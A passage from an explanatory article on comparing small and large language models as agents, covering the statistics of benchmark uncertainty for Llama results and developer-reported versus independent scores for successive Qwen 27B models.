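| Agent-As-Tool: steps | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Agent-As-Tool: time | 250 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Agent-As-Tool: overlap | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| Plan-Execute: steps | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Plan-Execute: time | 208 seconds | 382 seconds |
| Plan-Execute: overlap | 0.337 | 0.242 |

Llama 3.3 looks at least as good as the 405B model in Agent-As-Tool but much worse in Plan-Execute, where it took more than twice as many steps. It was also slower there despite being smaller, so a smaller model doesn't always make for a faster agent. Steps and time follow the same pattern on the 42 tasks that need several specialists.

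However, none of these numbers measures success. Overlap is especially misleading in Agent-As-Tool, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the lowest overlap score of all seven models (0.133) but the highest task completion rate (65%). Patel and colleagues warn that overlap captures similar wording rather than correct reasoning.

Their comments on task completion are less favourable to Llama 3.3. They group it with the smaller models, which they found weaker overall in Agent-As-Tool, though they don't compare it directly with the 405B in that passage. Llama 3.3 completed 50 of 65 tasks in sensing, diagnosis and forecasting, but only 7 of 36 involving work orders. Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model about a ninth of its size, completed 52 of the first group and 2 of the second.

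An 8-billion-parameter model was enough to match Llama 3.3 on the sensing, diagnosis and forecasting tasks, so a comparison limited to them would have made size look almost irrelevant. Patel and colleagues attribute the failures on work orders to the difficulty of coordinating a procedure over many steps. In the simulated software company, Llama 3.3 was weakest relative to the 405B model on project management, which also takes a good deal of coordination. Two benchmarks with such small counts can't establish that smaller models lag on coordination, but they suggest that a small model may match a large one on contained technical tasks well before it does so on organising them.

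## How much a score on 175 tasks can show

Xu and colleagues list one success rate for each model, with no error bars. If they had written a different set of 175 office tasks, or run Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B again on the same tasks, the counts of 13 and 12 completed tasks would probably have changed, and the order might have reversed.

### A range for each success rate

If the 175 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar office work, a model's score estimates its true success rate on that pool. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of such samples.

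The textbook method starts from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For Llama 3.1 405B, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so the interval is 3.5% to 11.3%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language-model benchmarks with many questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

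The approximation is poor when a model completes very few tasks. Llama 3.1 70B completed 3 of the 175 tasks, which gives a textbook interval of −0.2% to 3.6%, even though a success rate cannot be negative. For a model that completes no tasks, the interval shrinks to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model would never complete a task of that kind.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, averaged over success rates from 0 to 100%. The method does much worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model's true success rate were 1.7%, as Llama 3.1 70B's may be, a textbook interval from 175 tasks would miss it about one time in five.

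They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works backwards. For every possible true rate, it asks whether the observed count would be surprising, and keeps the rates for which it wouldn't be. The result is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table compares the two methods. Its last row covers the tasks that use OwnCloud, the firm's file store, where neither model completed anything.

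| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 13 of 175 | 3.5% to 11.3% | 4.4% to 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 12 of 175 | 3.1% to 10.6% | 4.0% to 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 3 of 175 | −0.2% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 4.9% |
| Either large model on OwnCloud tasks, 0 of 70 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.2% |

For the two models that nearly tied, the top of each interval is almost three times the bottom. Results for single departments are even less precise. A model that fails all 12 finance tasks could have a true success rate of up to 24% on such work.

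Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many questions a benchmark needs before the textbook method is safe, because the number depends on the case. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and does no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason not to use it.

### The one-task gap

The 405B model leads by 0.6 percentage points. To get the standard error of a difference between two separate estimates, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 2.75 points here. The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 0.6 points, give or take 5.4. The larger model could be 6 points better than Llama 3.3, or nearly 5 points worse. (A method built from the two Wilson intervals gives almost the same answer, from 6.2 points better to 5.1 worse, so the textbook approximation does little harm at counts of 12 and 13.)

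These data fit well with equal success rates, but also with true rates of 10% for the larger model and about 4% for the smaller one, in which case the larger model would finish more than twice as much work. An experiment too small to distinguish these possibilities would usually find no clear difference either way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the same point about comparing coding agents: "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal."

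A Bayesian calculation gives a 58% probability that the 405B model is truly better than Llama 3.3, and a 42% probability that it is worse. The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each model, then updates on the counts. The 58% is not far from the 50% it would be without the benchmark results.

Showing that two models are on par takes a different kind of test. Researchers first choose the largest gap that would still count as on par, say 2 percentage points, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If both models had a true success rate of 7%, they would need about 2,800 tasks per model for an 80% chance of ruling it out. Xu and colleagues used "on par" to describe two scores, which don't show that the models are equally capable.

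### Three tasks against twelve

The improvement from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B is much larger, from 3 completed tasks to 12. If the models were equally good, each of those 15 completions would be equally likely to come from either one, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then occur about 3.5% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a common check when counts are small, gives 3.1% because it also accounts for each model having only 175 tasks.

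That figure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were really equal. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant, and 0.03 is below that threshold. The Wilson intervals for the two models overlap slightly, between 4.0% and 4.9%, but this can happen even when a direct test shows a difference.

However, a p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when the results allow many comparisons. The five open-weight models form ten pairs, and all twelve models in the study form 66. If every model were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about three of the 66 pairs as different. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs the threshold becomes 0.005, so the Llama result is no longer significant.

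This correction is probably too strict here. Anyone interested in progress at a fixed size would have chosen to compare a model with its direct successor of the same size before seeing the scores. Fisher's test is also conservative with small counts, as Bowyer and colleagues note. A second pair of this kind, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter models, went from 2 tasks to 10, for a p-value of about 0.035. Combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.009, although this treats them as independent, and both pairs of models attempted the same tasks.

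The improvement at around 70 billion parameters is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Llama 3.3 completed four times as many tasks as its predecessor, and a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 14. There is reason to expect the true ratio to be below four. Jarmak points out that only unusually large estimates reach significance in a small study, so significant results tend to exaggerate the effect.

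### Comparing the models task by task

Both models attempted the same 175 tasks, but all the calculations so far treat them as if they had attempted different ones. A paired test, which compares the models on each task separately, is stronger. Some tasks are hard for every model, and a paired test cancels out most of the noise that this variation in difficulty adds to both scores in an unpaired test. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra runs.

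McNemar's test is the usual paired test for pass-or-fail results. It uses only the tasks that one model completed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, these tasks should split about evenly between them.

The Llama 405B model completed one more task than Llama 3.3, so however many tasks both completed, it must also have completed one more that the other did not. The numbers completed by only one model could be as low as 5 and 4, if the two share eight tasks, the most their results by department allow, or as high as 13 and 12, if they share none. A paired test would find no sign of a difference in either case, because the two numbers are as close as an odd total allows. The interval around the 0.6-point gap would be plus or minus 3.4 points with eight shared tasks and 5.6 points with none.

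Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the paired difference between the Llama models would have a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval of 3.9 points either way. Pairing would therefore reduce the uncertainty, but the larger model could still be more than 4 points better.

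Llama 3.1 70B completed only three tasks, so the two 70B models can have at most three completed tasks in common. If Llama 3.3 completed all three, the tasks that only one model completed split 9 to 0 in its favor, and the p-value is about 0.004. If it completed none of them, the split is 12 to 3 and the p-value is 0.035. A paired test would therefore find a significant difference at the usual threshold whatever the overlap, and if all three tasks overlap, the difference would remain significant after correction for ten comparisons.

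The exact answer requires results for each task. The Agent Company's *TheAgentCompany Experiments* repository is designed to hold them. Each submitted model has a folder with a file of checkpoint scores for every task and a log of what the agent did. With those files for the Llama models, anyone could run the paired tests on both success rates and partial scores.

### How many tasks would be enough

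The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired test at the 5% level, the number of tasks each model has to attempt is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. To separate a model that completes 7% of tasks from one that completes 10%, the formula gives about 1,350 tasks. A 3-point gap may sound trivial, but the second model would be finishing over 40% more work than the first.

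With 175 tasks, the same test would detect that gap about one time in six. If one model completes 7% of the tasks, a better model would have to complete about 17% for the test to detect the difference reliably.

Adding tasks is labor-intensive. The existing ones took about 17 person-hours each, so 1,350 would take around 23,000. A paired test, which compares the two models' results task by task, needs fewer tasks the more the models succeed on the same ones. It would need about 860 if the model scoring 10% completed half of the tasks that the model scoring 7% completed, and about 250 if it completed all of them.

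Because the formula divides by the squared difference, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. Miller and Jarmak both advise calculating this number before running a benchmark, and Jarmak suggests starting from the smallest difference that would change a decision. For someone choosing between the two Llama models, that difference might be quite large, since Llama 3.3 costs less than a third as much per attempt and could be the better buy even if it scored a few points lower.

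### Two sources of chance

A score can be off because the benchmark happened to include tasks that suit a model, or because the model happened to have a good run. Wang calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. The variances, which are the squares of the standard errors, add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance from chance within a run

Two imaginary agents each complete 12 of the 175 tasks. The first always completes the same 12 and fails the other 163, while the second has a 7% chance at every task. Running the first agent again would produce the same score, so all the uncertainty about its ability comes from the choice of tasks. For the second agent, all the uncertainty comes from luck, and the average over many runs would be very accurate. We can't distinguish the two agents from a single run, and the standard error formula gives 1.9 points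 for both.

Real agents lie somewhere in between. Miller considers a case where an agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Attempting each task twice and averaging the results cuts the variance by a third, and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

In a paired comparison, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so chance within a run makes up more of what is left. Wang found that this chance was usually the larger part, so averaging several runs helps a great deal. One of Wang's examples is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, nearly as many as the office benchmark. For models that answer about half the questions correctly, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to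 8, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Running the same agent ten times

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) directly measured chance within a run. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings, on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems. Each configuration attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

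Across ten identical runs of a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by at least 2.2 points and by as much as 6.0. Someone who ran a single attempt per task, as most researchers do, could have reported any of those ten scores. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that an improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may be due entirely to luck.

Temperature, the setting they varied, controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token. This should make every run identical in theory, but rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0 in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points across all the configurations at that temperature,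 no smaller than at the usual settings.

A tiny difference can grow because everything an agent writes becomes part of the input for its next step. On one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then the first planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the second planned to check the source code. The first attempt searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

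Lowering the temperature can also change what a benchmark measures. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B further trained for coding, in a simple scaffold they wrote. It solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at a temperature of 0. Miller had already warned against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

The choice of tasks adds about as much uncertainty as luck between runs, judging by their figures. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for the total standard error gives 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks. Because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total, the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Even the 6-point range understates the full uncertainty, because all ten runs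 used the same 500 problems.

If luck also accounts for half the variance in the Llama scores, a repeat run of either model would typically score 2 or 3 tasks above or below that model's average, so a one-task gap could easily reverse. Bjarnason and colleagues provide a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a given difference. At the typical level of variation they saw, it gives nine runs per agent for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. For the one-task gap between the Llama models, it gives 88 runs of each, which would cost about $64,000 at the prices Xu and colleagues paid. Those runs would only establish which model was better on these 175 tasks.

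In a small example from Jarmak, repeated runs nearly erased one coding-agent configuration's lead over another. In the initial test on five tasks, the lead was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three more runs of each configuration, the overall lead had fallen to 0.0035 and the lead on that task had vanished. Jarmak recommends routinely doing at least three runs, but warns that three may be too few to measure the variation well.

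### Best and worst of several attempts

Once an agent has attempted each task several times, its average success rate is only one of the things one can report. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

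pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over the tasks gives the score for the whole benchmark. For instance, if an agent succeeds on 3 of 10 attempts, there are 45 ways to pick two of the attempts. In 21 of them both are failures and in 3 both are successes, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary success rate.

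In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard for it, with a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 less than 1%. The agent solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, so its score depends a lot on which problems a benchmark includes.

The relevant score depends on the use. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep whatever works, so pass@5 is a reasonable guide. For someone who wants an agent to message the right colleague every morning without supervision, pass^5 matters more. Two models with the same success rate can differ widely on both scores, and a single run of the office benchmark can't measure either.

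### Errors that more tasks would not remove

Confidence intervals assume that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for a simulated company. OwnCloud, for example, shows users a welcome pop-up, and Xu and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands often got stuck because they couldn't close it. An obstacle like this can cause failures across many of the 70 OwnCloud tasks, so those tasks provide less information than 70 unrelated ones would. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. The intervals above for the Llama models don't account for related tasks, so they may be too narrow.

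The scaffold is another source of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions. They use a reliability coefficient that runs from 0, for a ranking that is all noise, to 1, for a perfectly repeatable one. In simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

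M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models. T is the variance that arises because different models suit different tasks, S is the variance that arises because different models suit different scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except S/s, which falls only if researchers test the models in more scaffolds.

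Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank complete agents much more reliably than the underlying models, with reliability coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 for agents and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the models' coefficients by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

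On the office benchmark, both Llama models ran only in the OpenHands scaffold, so the result is better evidence about those two agents than about the models in general. In the industrial maintenance tests, how the two models compared depended on the agent design.

The grading can also be wrong. A UK government team that rebuilt Xu and colleagues' benchmark found problems with many of the original scoring programs. Some rejected correct answers over small formatting differences, and others required results that weren't in the instructions. The team wrote improved versions, which users can switch on. Confidence intervals don't account for such mistakes, and one could erase a gap of 13 tasks to 12.

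## Successive models of about 27 billion parameters

The Llama comparison includes only two models of the same size. Alibaba's Qwen team released three dense models with 27 billion parameters in less than six months: Qwen3.5-27B on 24 February 2026, Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August.

Alibaba has since released another small model, Qwen4 35B A3B, which Artificial Analysis suggests using instead of Qwen3.8-27B. But the newer model is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, so it doesn't continue this series.

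### Three models with one architecture

All three models share every dimension that Qwen lists. Each has 64 layers, represents a token as 5,120 numbers and has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The layers come in 16 groups of four. In each group, three layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method that condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, and the fourth uses ordinary attention, which draws directly on every earlier token. The models also have the same numbers of attention heads and can handle 262,144 tokens of text without special settings. The only difference is the limit with special settings, which Qwen gives as 1,010,000 tokens for the first model and 1,000,000 for the latest.

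Any difference in their scores must therefore come from training or from how people run the models, not from size or architecture. It is harder to tell which part of the training changed than it was for Llama 3.3, where the evidence suggested that only post-training had. Qwen lists both pre-training and post-training for all three models but doesn't say whether the later two started from the first one's pre-trained parameters.

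### Agentic scores rose more than science scores

The table combines the scores Qwen published with each release. For the middle model, it also uses QXA's *Qwen3.6-27B*, a copy of Qwen's model card on Hugging Face. A dash means Qwen gave no score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 41.6 | 59.3 | – |
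| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks, later version | – | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Real software problems | 51.2 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Agentic coding | – | 13.3 | 42.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 56.2 | 63.9 | 84.3 |
| AndroidWorld | Operating a phone | 64.2 | 70.3 | 81.9 |
| JobBench | Professional work with messy files | – | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional projects, full marks only | – | 10.6 | 20.4 |
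| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.5 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 24.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 |

From April to August, the DeepSWE score tripled, the share of full marks on Agents' Last Exam nearly doubled, and the OSWorld-Verified score rose by 20 points. The GPQA Diamond score rose by only 1.4 points, or about three more correct answers out of 198.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. Qwen3.6-27B had only 12.2 points left to gain on GPQA Diamond but 86.7 on DeepSWE. One way to allow for this is to compare odds instead of percentages:

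odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of tasks or questions a model gets right. On GPQA Diamond the odds rose from 7.2 to 8.3, a factor of 1.15. On DeepSWE they rose by a factor of 4.8, on OSWorld-Verified by 3.0, on Agents' Last Exam by 2.2, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 1.6 and on SWE-bench Pro by 1.4. (JobBench scores are weighted rubrics, so odds are a looser fit there, but the factor would be 1.8.) The agentic gains are still larger after this adjustment, though much less uniformly so.

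Qwen3.6-27B got about three quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the size of its successor's 6.8-point gain. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.4, the same as on SWE-bench Pro, so the newer model's improvements don't divide cleanly between agentic and academic tests.

The largest gain in Qwen's tables is on BabyVision, which tests visual reasoning rather than agentic ability. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7 without running code, compared with 28.9 for Qwen3.6-27B.

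Some scores also fell from one model to the next. Qwen gave its February model 76.5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but later listed 69.1 for the April model and 79.5 for the August one. Most of the 10-point rise from April to August therefore reverses the earlier drop. The BabyVision score fell by less in April, from 34.8 to 28.9.

The April release had the more uneven gains of the two. It scored almost 18 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose only from 86.1 to 86.2. This is consistent with Qwen's earlier statement that the release would focus on agentic coding.

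Of these benchmarks, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam are the most similar to the simulated office where Xu and colleagues tested the Llama models. On Agents' Last Exam, the mean score, which includes partial credit, rose from 27.3 to 42.9. The share of projects with full marks rose proportionally more, as it did in the Llama comparison. Qwen3.8-27B still did not get full marks on about four out of five projects.

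### Qwen3.6-27B against Qwen3.5-397B-A17B

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* mainly claims that the new model beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Qwen released on 16 February, at coding. The table also includes two models that the announcement gives less attention: the 27B model from the Qwen3.5 generation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model from April. All the scores are Qwen's own.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
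|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.9 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 59.3 | 51.5 |
| SkillsBench | 30.0 | 27.2 | 48.2 | 28.7 |
| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 48.1 | 46.2 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 70.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
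| SimpleVQA | 67.1 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 58.9 |

The one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to five problems out of 500, well within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs. The lead is also weak evidence of catching up, because the gap was already small. Qwen3.5-27B, from the same generation as the 397B model, trailed it by only 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Pro.

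On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is more informative, February's 27B model trailed the 397B model by almost 11 points, while April's 27B model led the 397B model by almost 7. SkillsBench shows a similar reversal. Qwen ran 78 of its tasks five times each, and the final gap of 18 points is about 2.4 standard errors even ignoring the pairing of tasks and the repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

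On Claw-Eval, a set of agent tasks, Qwen3.6-27B was more consistent than the larger model. Their average scores were close, at 72.4 and 70.7, but Qwen3.6-27B led by 12.5 points on Pass^3, which requires success in all three attempts.

In the last four rows, by contrast, the larger model leads throughout, and a new generation of the small model closed almost none of the gap. On SimpleVQA, which asks factual questions about images, the 27B model was 11 points behind in both February and April. Llama 3.3 similarly made large gains in coding and small ones on tests of broad knowledge. Matching a large model on coding-agent tasks therefore doesn't make a small model its equal in general. A plausible reason for the difference is that facts take up room in a network's parameters, whereas a procedure such as reading an error message and trying again can be used in thousands of tasks.

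#### Which of the two is smaller

With 27 billion active parameters against 17 billion, the "smaller" model does about 59% more computation per token.

At two bytes per parameter, the 27B model takes up 54 gigabytes of memory and fits on one H100 chip, while the 397B model takes up 794 gigabytes and needs ten.

Prices reflect computation more than memory. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists the larger model at a blended price of $0.90 per million tokens and a speed of 83 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists the smaller model at the same price and 54 tokens per second. The cost per task was $0.29 for the 27B model and $0.36 for the 397B. These figures also depend on the hosting companies, but they suggest that users who pay by the token gained little from the smaller model. Llama 3.3 saved much more because both Llamas are dense, so the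 smaller one does less computation.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives a cleaner test because it has both fewer total parameters than the 397B model (about an eleventh as many) and fewer active ones (less than a fifth as many). Qwen released it exactly two months after the larger model. It trails by 1 to 3 points on both SWE-bench tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SkillsBench, and leads by about 2 points on Claw-Eval's Pass^3. This near match is stronger evidence of progress at small sizes than the win in Alibaba's announcement.

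### Weak points in the developer's scores

Qwen ran nearly all of these tests itself, on its own models, and chose which ones to publish. It also created three of the benchmarks in its August tables. On one of them, QwenSWEBench, the score rose from 49.3 to 79.0, the biggest gain on any of the text benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on QwenSWEBench but trails it by 5 on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and NL2Repo-Bench, which outsiders can run. A developer that writes a benchmark tends to have the same kinds of tasks in mind when it trains its models, so a gain on that benchmark may not carry over to other work.

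Qwen found faulty tasks in the public version of SWE-bench Pro, corrected them and ran the models again. The correction is reasonable, and comparisons among the Qwen models remain fair because they all ran on the corrected version. The score for Claude Opus 4.6, a recent frontier model, is the one Anthropic reported from its own setup, so it is not directly comparable with the Qwen scores. Qwen's table lists 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4 for Opus 4.6.

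The 8-point gap is not good evidence that small models have passed large ones. In April, Qwen ran Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, on its corrected tasks and measured 57.1. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at these tasks than the model it replaced, but it is much more likely that the two setups produce scores several points apart.

The test setup may also have changed within the Qwen series. QXA's copy of the April card describes an internal scaffold with a command line and file-editing tools, in which Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5 on SWE-bench Pro. In August Qwen again listed 53.5 for that model, but said it had tested every model except Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The two scaffolds could have produced the same score by chance. If Qwen carried over the old number, part of the rise from 53.5 to 61.7 comes from the change of scaffold.

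Unchanged models have received different scores before. Qwen reported a score of 72.4 on SWE-bench Verified when it released Qwen3.5-27B, and listed the same model at 75.0 two months later. Alibaba Cloud first reported 76.4 for the 397B model of the same generation, and that score was later listed as 76.2. These revisions reduced the gap between the two models by more than two thirds, from 4.0 points to 1.2.

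Qwen does not name the scaffold or any judge it used for JobBench and Agents' Last Exam. Li and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.4's JobBench score by almost 6 points, so Qwen's scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. The 11.6-point rise between Qwen's own two models is more reliable, provided Qwen ran both the same way.

#### One model, from 67.8% to 90.0%

The scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. In a post on Qwen's Hugging Face page, an independent researcher who uses the name mrguo6221 reported running Qwen3.6-27B, without any further training, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 67.8% in mini-swe-agent, a simple public scaffold, and 90.0% in Claude Code with about 47,000 lines of additional software between the scaffold and the model.

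The higher figure includes some attempts repeated after software crashes and four problems that the researcher re-evaluated with a working internet service. Without those allowances, it is 88.0%. Replacing Claude Code with Qwen's own command-line agent gave 87.4%, or 85.4% without the allowances, so most of the gain must come from the additional software.

That software is closed-source, so other people can check the submitted answers but not how the system arrived at them. The project also took three months, and a system developed with one benchmark in mind may do less well on others. Even so, scores differ by about 20 points between scaffolds, far more than the 2.2 points between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B on the same benchmark.

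### Independent results

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into a single index, so its scores are the best check on Qwen's numbers. It keeps replacing the tests with harder ones, so the same model scores lower on each new version of the index. The table shows the scores that are still available for these models with reasoning switched on.

| Version of the index | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
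|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 42 | 45.8 | – | – |
| 4.1.1 | – | 38 | 52 | 34 |
| 4.3.2 | 23 (estimate) | – | 34 | – |
| 5.0.2 | – | – | 20 | – |

The scores in the first row are second-hand. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* relays the score of Qwen3.5-27B from a comparison that Artificial Analysis published on 14 April, and Design for Online's *Qwen* relays a preliminary score for Qwen3.6-27B. Both scores probably use the same version of the index. The 52 in the second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Sonnet 4.6 scores 48 both there and on version 4.1.1, so the two scales appear to match.

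The newer model scores higher in every row. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the drop from 42 in the spring to 20 in December doesn't mean that Qwen's 27B models got worse. Qwen3.8-27B scores 14 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B and also outscores Sonnet 4.6, which is much more expensive to run. Artificial Analysis and Qwen agree that the 27B models have improved.

They also partly agree about the 397B model. On version 4.1.1, Qwen3.6-27B leads it by 38 to 34. With reasoning switched off, so that neither model writes out its reasoning first, Qwen3.6-27B drops to 31 and the 397B model only to 33, which puts the larger model ahead.

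For four individual tests, it is possible to put the two sets of figures side by side.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B, by Qwen | Qwen3.6-27B, by Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8-27B, by Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B, by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | – | 73.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0 | 21.6 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| IFBench | 69.1 | 67.6 | 79.5 | – |

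Artificial Analysis measured higher scores for the August model than Qwen did on all three tests that both ran, so there is no sign that Qwen inflated its own scores for that model. For the April model, Artificial Analysis measured somewhat lower scores than Qwen did.

Because of these differences, the gains on the science tests are larger in Artificial Analysis's figures than in Qwen's. Between the two models, Artificial Analysis's scores rose by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 12.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 1.4 and 6.8 in Qwen's figures. The larger gains raise the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, roughly the same as the increase on JobBench in Qwen's figures. The April figures were preliminary, and Artificial Analysis may have changed its procedure in the meantime. Still, it would be premature to conclude that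 Qwen improved its models' agentic ability but not their scientific ability.

Artificial Analysis gives no results for Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE, OSWorld-Verified, JobBench or Agents' Last Exam, so the largest agentic gains in the series rest only on Qwen's own reported results.

#### What happened when the tests got harder

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the August score of 52 was one point below the scores of two far larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion. It also equalled the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of unknown size. Willison called Qwen's model "truly astonishing" (*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

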